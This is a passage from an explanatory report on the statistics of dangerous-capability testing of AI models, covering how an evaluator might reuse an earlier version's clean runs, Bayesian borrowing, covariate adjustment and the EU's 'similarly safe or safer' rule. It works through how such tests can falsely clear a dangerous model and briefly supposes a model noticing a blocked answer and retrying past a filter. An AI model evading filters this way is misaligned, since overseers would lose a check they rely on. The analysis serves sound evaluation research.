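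The FDA accepts that calibrating type I error may be inappropriate when a trial borrows information, if the agency and the company agree. The company would then report measures such as the probability of a correct decision and Bayesian power (the probability of success averaged over a prior), and should calculate them under several design priors, including pessimistic ones. For an evaluator, a pessimistic design prior would include versions that have reached 1% despite the old version's clean record.

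The draft gives two reasons not to use the type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier data. First, the rate is calculated assuming no effect, which contradicts a prior that expects one. Second, dynamic borrowing reduces the weight on old data when new results conflict with them, but clean runs from a version at the 1% threshold would not conflict with a clean archive.

In return for this flexibility, the FDA asks companies for:

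- a prior specified in advance that takes account of unfavourable evidence, as in its 2010 guidance on medical devices
- an explanation of why a design without borrowing would not be feasible
- a discount that reflects the remaining doubt about whether the old data are relevant
- simulations of conflict between the prior and the new data, including cases where the treatment has no effect, with the code
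- sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors and different amounts of borrowing
- a comparison with simpler designs, if the proposed design is complex.

The FDA explains the need for a discount with an example that closely resembles the 300 clean runs. If a trial in children used adult results at full weight, those results would often be enough to meet the success criterion, whatever happened in the children. The draft also describes Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections, as a case in which borrowing supported an approval. The FDA approved it in 2022 after a phase 3 trial whose main analysis included data from a phase 2 trial.

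The guidance is not binding. Calderazzo and colleagues still called it a draft in July 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

### The dispute over type I error

Some Bayesian statisticians object to any link between posterior probabilities and type I error limits. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports biostatistician Frank Harrell's view that "wedding" the two creates confusion, because decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the data. Arjas and Gasbarra call the combination internally inconsistent and argue that it brings back the penalty for checking results early, which a Bayesian analysis would otherwise avoid.

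*Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) defends the FDA's compromise of keeping type I error control only for priors that add no information. A Bayesian analysis with such a prior works much like a conventional one, so there is little reason to drop the usual standard.

In Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland warns that the new freedom may let researchers massage their data towards the result they want. The running example shows how easily this could happen. After the same 148 clean runs, a developer who claims a 5% prior chance of danger reports a 1.4% chance, while a sceptic who starts from 20% reports 6.1%, so only the developer's figure is below 5%.

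Fixing the prior before the new runs prevents the developer from adjusting it to fit them. The FDA adds that choosing the borrowing method before seeing the old trials' results can help. An evaluator who already knows that the archive is clean can't do this, so someone who hasn't seen the results would have to choose the method.

Calderazzo and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that a high error rate at an improbable value matters little if the prior and the losses assigned to errors are right. But they add that either could be wrong, and that a design with reasonable error rates across the plausible range would then do less damage. An evaluator could follow this advice for the 148-run test by reporting both the 2.8% chance that a cleared model is dangerous and the 22.6% false clearance rate at the threshold.

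### Whether a drug regulator's reasons apply to AI

Drug regulators relax error limits mainly because they cannot always get enough patients. In announcing the draft, the FDA said that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are fewer patients. The draft also mentions ethical limits on trials. Giving more patients a placebo can mean withholding a treatment that may help them, and rejecting a drug may leave patients without a good alternative.

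An evaluator can usually pay for more runs and do many at once, so it would struggle to show, as the FDA asks of drug companies, that a test without borrowing is not feasible. Suppose the first 148 runs are clean and the evaluator is considering another 151. With the 10% prior, there is a 2.8% chance that the version shows the capability in 1% of runs. If it does, the extra runs have a 78% chance of revealing the capability. Overall, they have about a 2.2% chance of preventing a false clearance.

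OpenAI's two models cost $168 to $429 per run on AISI's simulated network. At that price, the extra runs would cost about $25,000 to $65,000, and they would be worth doing if a false clearance would cause more than about $1.1 million to $2.9 million of harm. This leaves out the cost of delaying a safe version. If a safe version's rate were 0.1%, it would show the capability at least once in the extra runs 14% of the time. These sums are still small compared with the damage that developers and governments test for.

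Leniency is easier to justify when the full test is impractical, as it could be with a 0.1% threshold. A higher limit might also be acceptable if other safeguards would catch the capability after release. But the less an evaluator tests, the more the conclusion depends on the prior. After 12 clean runs, about as many as AISI made with each of the OpenAI models, an initial 10% chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 9.1%.

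## Covariate adjustment with earlier results

Covariate adjustment, the alternative to borrowing, uses old results to predict how the new version will do on each task. The evaluator then runs the new version on a random sample of tasks and uses those results to correct the predictions.

### Correcting a prediction with fresh runs

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large pool and runs the new version once on each. For each task, Y is 1 if the new version succeeds and 0 if it fails, and X is the success rate predicted from earlier models' results. The evaluator can calculate X for every task without running the new version, so μ, the average of X over the whole pool, is known exactly. The adjusted estimate of the new version's success rate is

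Ȳ − b(X̄ − μ),

where Ȳ and X̄ are averages over the n tested tasks and b sets the strength of the correction. If the sample happens to contain too many easy tasks, X̄ is above μ and the formula lowers the estimate. Statisticians call X a control variate.

For example, suppose earlier models passed 80% of an ordinary benchmark's easy tasks and 20% of its hard tasks. Half the tasks in the benchmark are easy, so μ is 50%. The evaluator tests the new version on 100 random tasks, 56 of them easy, and the new version passes 54. The average prediction for those 100 tasks is 53.6%, which is 3.6 points above μ. With b = 1, the evaluator subtracts those 3.6 points from the 54% pass rate, so the adjusted estimate is 50.4%.

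The variance of the adjusted estimate is

(1/n) × [Var(Y) − 2b Cov(X, Y) + b² Var(X)].

This is smallest when b = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), the slope of a regression of Y on X. Substituting that value gives

(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Without adjustment, the variance is Var(Y) / n, so the adjustment reduces it by a fraction ρ². If the new version also passes 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, ρ² is 0.36, and 64 tasks with adjustment give as precise an estimate as 100 without it.

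### What a wrong prediction costs

In a random sample, X̄ equals μ on average, whether or not the predictions are accurate. The correction therefore averages zero for any fixed b, and the adjusted estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the new version is much better than its predecessors and passes 90% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. The old results predict a success rate of 50%, but the true rate is 80%, and the adjusted estimate still averages 80%. However, the success rates on easy and hard tasks now differ by only 20 points, so ρ² falls from 0.36 to 0.06 and the adjustment saves almost nothing.

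A poor choice of b can make the estimate less precise than a simple average. If the new version passed half of the tasks of each kind, the predictions would be useless, and an evaluator who kept b = 1 would raise the variance by 36%. Estimating b from the fresh runs usually avoids this, since the estimated slope will be close to zero, but it introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

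The argument fails if the evaluator doesn't choose tasks at random. If the much-improved version attempted only easy tasks, it would pass 90% of them. With b = 1, the formula would subtract 30 points, because the average prediction for easy tasks is 30 points above the average for all tasks. It would then give 60%, when the true rate is 80%.

### Prognostic scores and augmented weighting

Clinical trials use the same idea. In prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA), a statistical model trained on past patients predicts how each new patient would do under the control treatment. The trial's analysis includes this prediction, called the prognostic score, as a covariate. Random assignment serves the same purpose as the evaluator's random sampling, because it makes the average score equal in the treated and control groups except for chance differences. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with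 the outcome, the trial needs about 25% fewer patients.

Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW) extends the method to samples in which some tasks have a higher chance of selection than others. If m_j is the predicted result on task j, y_j is the actual result and π_j is the task's chance of selection, the estimate for a pool of N tasks is

(1/N) × [sum of m_j over all tasks + sum of (y_j − m_j) / π_j over tested tasks].

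The first sum is the prediction, and the second corrects the prediction's errors. A task with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times in the correction, because it also represents tasks that the evaluator didn't draw. If every task has the same chance of selection, the formula reduces to the control-variate estimate with b = 1.

Many AI papers use the name *prediction-powered inference* for closely related methods. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends recalibrating predictions against actual outcomes, which has much the same effect as estimating b. AIPW requires every task to have some chance of selection, because no correction can reveal successes on tasks that the evaluator could never have drawn.

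### Results on AI benchmarks

A large archive of old results can make the predictions very useful. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), which represents each model by a set of abilities and each question by the abilities it requires. FAQ estimates the questions' requirements from old results. It then picks questions for the new model one at a time, favouring those whose results are hard to predict or would give the most information about the model's abilities. It weights the results to correct for this uneven selection, as AIPW does.

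Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, using results from the older half to evaluate the newer half. With a complete archive, FAQ was as precise as a random sample four to five times as large. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,000 questions, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave as precise an estimate as about 7,500 random ones. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, for recent models as well as older ones. When the archive contained only 0.1% of the old results, the advantage was small.

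The newer models in this test were not necessarily stronger than the older ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the case where they are in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods of estimating scores on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 questions for each model under test. When old and new models came from the same random mix, the two best methods reduced average error by 37% and 42% compared with a simple average over random questions. Both used regression to predict the full score directly from the 50 answers, without correcting for prediction errors.

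When the models under test were stronger than those in the archive, most methods did no better than the simple average. Only AIPW consistently beat it, and its advantage shrank as the gap in ability grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails on new models of unknown ability, where it is most needed.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern with a more accurate regression method. Their method selects questions that are informative about the overall score but overlap little with each other, then predicts the score from the individual answers and from pairs of answers. Bowyer and colleagues trained it on 30 models and gave it 10% of each benchmark's questions. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points.

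| Old models used for training | Models under test | Regression | Simple average | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A representative mix | Similar models | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| From the weakest 70% | The strongest 30% | 8.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| From the weakest 50% | The strongest 30% | 11.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The regression method had the smallest errors on similar models and by far the largest on stronger ones. AIPW was never much worse than the simple average, but it never saved many questions either. Its errors imply a saving of about 27% when the models were similar and about 12% when the new ones were much stronger, though the 12% saving was within the margin of error.

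When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole model family, such as Qwen or Google's models, the regression method's error stayed at 1.9 points. But the method failed when the new models were more capable than any in its training data, as a developer's new flagship usually is.

In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that using old models' responses may help less when a new model is much better. They recommend checking shortened benchmarks against newly released models and updating them regularly. They also distinguish methods that estimate the original benchmark's score from methods that drop easy or uninformative questions and report a score on the rest. An evaluator who dropped questions would need a new threshold, because the capability rate would refer to a different set of tasks.

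Old data can also help when people grade the outputs. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses past evaluation rounds to estimate how reliable each grader is, then adjusts for features of the prompts. The researchers tested it on two datasets from a company that evaluates models for generating 3D objects. The covariate was GPT-5's predictions of the grades in one dataset and the wording of the prompts in the other. The adjustment reduced the standard deviation of the estimates by about 5% to 10%, equivalent to grading 10% to 19% fewer outputs.

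HERO takes the covariate's average, μ, from past rounds, so it assumes that the mix of prompts has not changed. In the earlier example, suppose μ came from an old pool in which half the tasks were easy, but 60% of the current pool was easy. The adjusted estimate would be six points too low, no matter how many runs the evaluator made. Calculating μ from the current pool avoids this problem.

### Why rare capabilities leave little to gain

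Suppose a model at the 1% threshold can succeed only on a known fifth of the tasks, where its success rate is 5%. The evaluator therefore has a perfect guide to where successes can occur. The total variance of the outcomes is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The part that the guide explains is the variance between the two groups of tasks,

0.2 × 0.05² − 0.01² = 0.0004.

So ρ² is 0.0004 / 0.0099, or about 4%. The guide explains so little of the variance because the model fails 95% of the time even on the tasks it can do, and nothing about the task predicts which attempts will succeed.

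More generally, if a model succeeds at a rate r on a fraction f of the tasks and never on the rest,

ρ² = r(1 − f) / (1 − fr).

If f is small, this is close to r. To halve the variance at an overall rate of 1%, old results would have to identify the 2% of tasks on which the new version succeeds about half the time. Some capabilities may be this concentrated, but old runs that all failed can't show which tasks those are. The old version in the running example failed all 300 runs, so its results predict a rate of zero for every task, and a constant prediction provides no adjustment. The evaluator would need results from other models that sometimes succeed, or a finer measure such as how many milestones the old version reached.

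If the fresh runs are also clean, the evaluator can't learn from them how the covariate relates to success. The estimated slope is zero, so the adjusted and unadjusted estimates are both zero. The standard error is also zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to zero whether the evaluator made ten runs or 299.

Fixing the slope in advance gives an interval with some width, but the interval is unreliable. Suppose the evaluator sets b = 1 and predicts 5% for the suspect fifth of the tasks and zero for the rest. After 15 clean runs, three of them on suspect tasks, the adjusted estimate is zero and the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 0.9%, so the model would pass. But a model exactly at the threshold would produce 15 clean runs 86% of the time. The standard error reflects only differences between the evaluator's predictions,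 because the outcomes were all the same.

The published methods have this weakness too. FAQ's intervals rely on a normal approximation, which works for benchmark scores because the sample contains many successes and many failures. Wu and colleagues note that a standard bound without this approximation can be too wide to be useful. With 1,200 questions, it allowed an error of 1.57 in either direction, although a success rate can only lie between 0 and 1. HERO's theory assumes that the rate is not close to 0 or 1.

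An exact calculation confirms that knowing where successes can occur saves very few runs if the evaluator still tests all kinds of task in proportion. With a fifth of the runs on the suspect tasks, a model at the threshold has a 0.95^59, or 4.8%, chance of no successes in 59 runs on those tasks and 236 on the others. The total of 295 runs is four fewer than the zero-success rule requires. Even this saving assumes that the model never succeeds on the other tasks. If its capability is spread evenly over the pool, the evaluator needs all 299 runs.

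### Using old results to choose the tasks

Old results could save far more runs if the evaluator used them to decide where to test. In the example, the 236 runs outside the suspect fifth are certain to be clean, so they provide no information. An evaluator who skipped them would need only 59 clean runs, 80% fewer.

The table shows what happens if the old results are wrong and a threshold model would get some of its successes on tasks the evaluator skipped. The overall capability rate is 1% in every row.

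| Share of successes in the suspect fifth | False clearance after 59 clean runs there | Clean runs needed there for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 90% | 6.6% | 66 |
| 75% | 10.5% | 79 |
| 50% | 22% | 119 |
| 20% (spread evenly) | 55% | 299 |

If half the successes are on other tasks, the success rate on the suspect tasks is only 2.5%, and the model passes 22% of the time. If all of them are on other tasks, it always passes. The evaluator can't detect this from the runs, because they never include the tasks on which the model would succeed.

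Targeted testing therefore requires an exchangeability assumption again. The evaluator assumes that the old and new versions succeed on the same kinds of task, even if they don't succeed equally often. An update can easily break this assumption. For example, if earlier models failed a group of tasks because they couldn't use a particular tool, training the new version to use it could make all of those tasks possible at once.

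Giving every task some chance of selection offers partial protection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does this to estimate how often models fail at easy maths problems. The method starts by drawing problems at random, then over ten rounds increasingly favours problems containing names and numbers that appeared in the failures. It always draws between 10% and 50% of problems, depending on the setting, from the original distribution. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

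In some cases, failures were concentrated enough for this to work well. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, about 82% of the failures on one type of problem involved the fraction 2/7. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another type, but no other type gave a saving of more than about 17-fold.

The method uses the same model's failures to adjust its sampling distribution, so a round without failures leaves the distribution unchanged. An evaluator looking for rare successes would have the same difficulty, and if no run succeeds, there are no successes to reweight. The number of clean runs needed for clearance then depends on how often the evaluator tested each kind of task. If half the runs came from the suspect fifth of tasks and half from the whole pool, 99 clean runs would be enough if all successes lay in that fifth. If they all lay outside it, the evaluator would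 need 598, twice as many as without targeting.

BRIDGE, a design for medical trials, goes further and reuses old results directly wherever the old and new AI models agree. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* for models that identify patients at high risk of a disease. If both models would flag a patient, researchers can reuse that patient's data from the old model's trial. They recruit the full number of patients needed from those whom only the new model flags, but recruit patients whom both models flag only to make up any shortfall in the reused data.

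The saving depends on how often the models agree. Nercessian and colleagues checked how many of the cases in each new model's highest-risk 5% were also in an older model's highest-risk 5%. The overlap ranged from 2.5%, for two breast cancer models trained to predict different things, to 64.8%, for two sepsis models. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, reusing data cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million while keeping 80% power.

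BRIDGE also relies on exchangeability, here between patients with the same characteristics and the same recommendation. Nercessian and colleagues' checklist for this assumption covers the patients, the treatment, how researchers measure outcomes and whether doctors follow the model's advice. The assumption is plausible because a risk model affects patients only through the treatment they receive, so it doesn't matter which model recommended a given scan.

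A dangerous-capability test has no such intermediate step. The new version's actions determine the outcome, and the evaluator has to run the new version to find out whether they match the old version's. Reuse could still help when grading answers costs more than running the model, for example when experts have to judge whether laboratory instructions would work. If the new version gave an answer that experts had already graded, the evaluator could reuse the grade.

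An evaluator can also use old results to choose the order of testing, without assuming exchangeability. The evaluator could start with 59 runs on the suspect fifth of the tasks, then make 240 on the rest, and pass the model if all 299 are clean. The chance of false clearance stays within 5% wherever the successes lie, provided the evaluator draws tasks at random within each group. A safe model needs as many runs as before. But if a model at the threshold can succeed only on the suspect tasks, the evaluator can stop at its first success, after about 20 runs on average instead of about 100 in random order.

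## Arguing that a new version is no more dangerous than the last

Engineers who certify safety-critical software also have to decide how much the old version's record should count after an update. A reactor protection system or a self-driving car may run for years without an accident before its maker changes the code. Some reliability researchers ask how confident an assessor can be that the new version is no worse than the old one, rather than judging the two versions exchangeable. They then calculate how much testing that confidence can replace.

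IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Under that rule, the previous version's 300 clean runs would not count as evidence that the new version is safe. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say how much less relevant the old record becomes after a change.

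Some regulators accept comparisons with an older system. The FDA has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires any change to leave the system at least as safe overall as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite both examples in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, and turn such comparisons into a probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. For an AI evaluator, a failure would be a run in which the dangerous capability appears.

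### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full prior, but assessors rarely have evidence about every possible rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then finds the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose the evaluator will claim only a 90% chance that the new version's capability rate is 0.1% or lower. The worst prior consistent with this claim puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above the 1% threshold. This is the worst case because a clean record would be more reassuring if the safe rate were lower, which would make clean runs more likely from a safe model, or if the dangerous rate were higher, which would make them less likely from a dangerous one.

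After n clean runs, the probability that the rate is at or below the threshold p₀ is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)^n],

where ε is the lower rate that the evaluator believes the model meets and θ is the confidence in that belief. With θ = 90% and ε = 0.1%, this reaches 95% after 83 clean runs, the same number as in the earlier cost calculation, which used the same two-point prior. It looked like a simplification there, but it is also the most cautious reading of the 90% belief.

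Salako and colleagues apply the formula to a self-driving car that should cause no more than one fatal accident in 10^8 miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. They assume 90% confidence that the car meets a stricter engineering goal of one in 10^10 miles. The car then needs 7.55 × 10^7 miles without a fatal accident to reach 95% confidence that it meets the 10^8-mile requirement. The zero-success rule would require about 3 × 10^8 miles, so assuming 90% confidence in the stricter goal reduces the testing by about three-quarters.

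The result is only as reliable as the 90% belief. The 83-run test still does not meet the strict error limit, because a model at the 1% threshold would pass the test 43% of the time.

### Why the old version's record is not a cautious prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution of possible rates as the prior for the new version is optimistic once the new version has passed some tests. This is true even if the evaluator is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, which might make the prior seem cautious.

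Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old version's rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. If the evaluator uses this as the new version's prior, 50 clean runs lower the chance that the new version is dangerous to 0.9%, because a model with a 5% rate would seldom produce them. But the update might have reduced a 5% rate to just above 1%. Such a model would still be dangerous, and it would produce 50 clean runs much more often, so they would lower the chance of danger only to 6.6%.

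A small doubt about the improvement can also outweigh precise knowledge of the old version. Littlewood and colleagues show that if the old rate is known to be p_A and the evaluator has confidence c that the new rate is no higher, the new version's expected rate before testing can be as high as

1 − c(1 − p_A).

If the old version's rate was 0.1% and the evaluator is 95% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, the new version's expected rate could still be as high as 5.1%, because the evaluator has set no limit on how dangerous it might be in the remaining 5% of cases.

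### Combining the two records

Let x_A and x_B be the old and new versions' rates, and let n_A and n_B be their numbers of clean runs. If all the runs are independent, the probability of both clean records is

L(x_A, x_B) = (1 − x_A)^n_A × (1 − x_B)^n_B.

The two versions' rates are separate unknowns, so the evaluator can learn about the new version from the old runs only through prior beliefs that connect the rates. Salako and colleagues study two main forms of this connection.

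In the simpler form of the claim, the assessor states a single probability φ that the new version's rate is no higher than the old version's. The assessor can also state this probability for the case where the old rate is below some limit. The stronger form requires the probability to be φ within each of three ranges of the old rate, so that the assessor's doubts cannot all fall in the range where the old rate was very low.

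With the simpler form, and the same confidence θ that each version meets the goal ε, the posterior probability that the new version's rate is at or below the threshold is at least

(φ + θ − 1) L(ε, ε) / [(φ + θ − 1) L(ε, ε) + (1 − φ) L(p_l, p₀) + (φ − θ) L(p₀, p₀)].

Here p_l is the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. The bound applies when φ > θ > 50% and the old version has at least one clean run. It comes from a worst-case prior with four possibilities, shown here for φ = 95% and θ = 90%.

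| Old version's rate | New version's rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| ε (meets the goal) | ε (meets the goal) | φ + θ − 1 = 85% |
| p_l (as low as possible) | Just above p₀ (dangerous) | 1 − φ = 5% |
| Just above p₀ (dangerous) | Just above p₀ (dangerous) | φ − θ = 5% |
| 100% | ε (meets the goal) | 1 − φ = 5% |

The last possibility does not appear in the bound because a single clean run of the old version rules it out.

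### How old evidence changes the requirement

For the self-driving car, the bound gives the following requirements for 95% confidence if the lowest possible rate is 10^−15 per mile, as Salako and colleagues assume.

| Clean miles by the old version | Clean miles needed by the new version |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
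| 6.4 billion | 76 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1 billion |

At best, the old version's record replaces more than three-quarters of the testing the new version needs. But after the old version has driven about 460 million miles without a failure, further success increases the testing the new version needs, without limit. Salako and colleagues find such turning points between 460 million and 529 million miles for three sets of prior beliefs.

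The initial rise occurs because the worst-case prior includes a 5% chance that the old version always fails while the new one is safe. Once the old version drives one mile without failing, that case is ruled out. Because the new version was safe in that case, confidence in its safety falls from 90% to 89.5%.

After that, more clean miles by the old version have two opposing effects. They make it less likely that both versions are dangerous, which favors the new one. They also make it more likely that the old version is exceptionally safe rather than merely good, which counts against the new one because, in the worst-case prior, an exceptionally safe old version always has a dangerous successor. By 460 million miles, the old version's record has almost ruled out the possibility that both are dangerous, so only the second effect remains. Eventually, every 99 additional clean miles by the old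 version add about one mile to the distance the new version must drive.

The assessor said only that the new version had a 95% chance of being no worse than the old one, and did not say when the other 5% would occur. This allows a worst-case prior in which an excellent version is especially likely to have a bad successor, which few people would believe. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this prior, and suggest treating an absurd result as a sign that the assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports.

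An AI evaluator could reach the turning point with a much smaller archive. With a 1% threshold, a 0.1% goal, a lowest possible rate of zero and the same values of θ and φ, 300 clean runs of the old version reduce the number of clean runs the new version needs from 83 to 51. That number is lowest, at 49, with 219 clean runs of the old version, so the 300 in the running example are already too many. With 1,000 clean runs of the old version, the new version would need 123.

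The result also depends heavily on φ. If the evaluator were only 80% sure that the new version was no worse, counting the 300 old runs would raise the requirement from 83 runs to 129. The bound does not depend on φ when φ is below θ. If the evaluator were 97% sure, the new version would need no runs. A model at the threshold would pass the 51-run test 60% of the time, compared with 43% for the 83-run test.

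### Improvement whatever the old rate was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes the paradox with a stronger claim, called unconditional improvement. This claim is that the new version has the same probability φ of being no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true rate is. The assessor then cannot doubt the improvement only in cases where the old version was excellent.

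Whether this claim is justified depends on how the new version was made. If a manufacturer builds a replacement from scratch with better methods, the evidence might be that 95% of systems built that way are no worse than those built the old way. This compares two groups of systems, so it doesn't settle whether the replacement is worse than an unusually good old system. If the manufacturer instead adds an independent safety monitor to the existing system, the new system should fail only when the old one would have, so its failure rate should be no higher, whatever the old rate was. The remaining doubt is whether there are mistakes in the design or analysis.

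Under unconditional improvement, more clean runs of the old version never reduce confidence in the new one. As the old record grows, the lower bound on that confidence approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n_B / [φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)^n_B].

This is the formula for a single system, with φ in place of θ. If the old record is long enough, the evaluator can therefore use 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than its predecessor in place of 90% confidence that it meets the goal. Reaching 99% confidence that the rate is below 1% would then take 183 fresh clean runs instead of 265.

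If the evaluator requires only 95% confidence, the claim of improvement already provides it, and the new version needs no runs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention this as a theoretical possibility. The decision would then depend entirely on whether the 95% was right. Their theorem also covers only the limit of a very long record, so it gives no figure for an archive of 300 runs.

### Doubts about independence

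All these calculations assume independent runs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt that assumption. Their model has a failure rate x and a probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean runs is then

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1).

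If λ equals x, the runs are independent and the probability of a clean record is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, the system fails on either every run or none, so the probability is 1 − x however long the test is. A model at the 1% threshold would then have a 99% chance of passing a test of any length.

Salako and Zhao assigned a 5% prior probability to positive correlation and tried several prior distributions for the failure rate. As clean runs accumulated, conservative confidence in the system rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. They prove that confidence always ends up falling towards zero if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. Allowing for negative correlation, where failures tend to be spread out, made no visible difference.

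A simplified version of the evaluator's problem shows the same pattern. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% with independent runs, a 5% chance that it is 1% with independent runs, and a 5% chance that it is 1% with completely correlated runs. Confidence that the model is safe peaks at 92.9% after about 220 clean runs and never reaches 95%. It falls to 87% after 1,000 clean runs and to 47% after 3,000. Even a safe model, with a rate of 0.1%, would rarely produce 3,000 clean runs in a row, so such a record suggests that something may be wrong with the test.

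Salako and Zhao give two possible explanations for a suspiciously clean record: the tests were too easy for the software, or the checking procedure missed its failures. In a dangerous-capability test, the equivalents would be tasks that are too hard for reasons unrelated to the capability, such as a broken tool, and a grader that misses successes. Running the same test more times would not fix either problem.

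### How the worst case depends on the claim

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst-case probability that software will work without failure in future. Each prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs gives a separate inference problem, and the method finds the lowest probability across all of them. The method could suit an evaluator who wants to know how likely a dangerous capability is to appear in a given number of uses after release.

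Under a flat prior, 4,602 clean uses give a 99.0% probability that the next 46 will also be clean, or an 82.2% probability for the next 1,000. A less detailed version of the same beliefs states only how likely the failure rate per use is to be below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. Within each range, the method assumes the distribution least favorable to the claim. The software then needs 46,861 clean uses to support the claim about the next 46, and 51,882 to support the claim about the next 1,000.

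The tenfold difference shows how much of the original confidence came from the flat prior's exact shape. Dividing the range of rates more finely would bring the two results closer together. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is conservative about the capability rate may not be conservative about future use. Salako and Muhammad therefore call the method's conservatism relative.

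### When the claim is plausible for AI models

For an AI model, the claim is easiest to defend if the developer changes only the safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous answers works much like an added safety monitor, because the model would also have given any dangerous answer that gets past the filter if the filter weren't there. This argument could fail if the model can detect that the filter has blocked an answer and try again, because the extra attempts might succeed where the old system would have failed. The argument also applies only to tests of the model with its safeguards, since the update doesn't change the underlying model.

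A smaller distilled model, which a developer trains to imitate a larger model's answers, is also likely to be less capable than the original. But this is a generalization, and a particular distilled model could be better at one dangerous task, for example because its training concentrated on programming. This makes the case more like the replacement built by better methods than the added monitor.

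The evaluator would also need evidence for the value of φ. Salako and colleagues recommend basing it on the history of similar systems. If 20 earlier distilled models had all been no more capable than their originals, a flat prior would give the next one a 95% chance of being no more capable. But for rare capabilities, collecting such a history would take a very large number of runs. An evaluator would need about 18,500 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one with a rate of 0.2% was more capable than one with a rate of 0.1%. Comparisons on easier tasks would need fewer runs, but the models might rank differently on the dangerous ones.

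A more capable AI model should usually be expected to be more dangerous than its predecessor. Engineers try to remove a car's failures, so an update is likely to reduce them, although Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a car's performance can improve without its safety improving. A dangerous capability in an AI model, however, is something the model succeeds at, so general improvements in programming or planning can make it more common.

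The evaluator could instead claim that the new version is worse by no more than a certain factor. As with a trend in capability, this requires a longer clean record from the old version. If the new rate could be up to five times the old one, the old version would need 1,497 clean runs. The evaluator would also need a reason to rule out a larger jump in capability.

Salako and colleagues warn assessors not to choose the form of the claim that gives the most favourable result, which they call unethical and dangerous. The evidence available before the test should determine the claim.

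### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already uses a comparison of this kind. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

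The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a safe reference model. The developer compares single versions of the models separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

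- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

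- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
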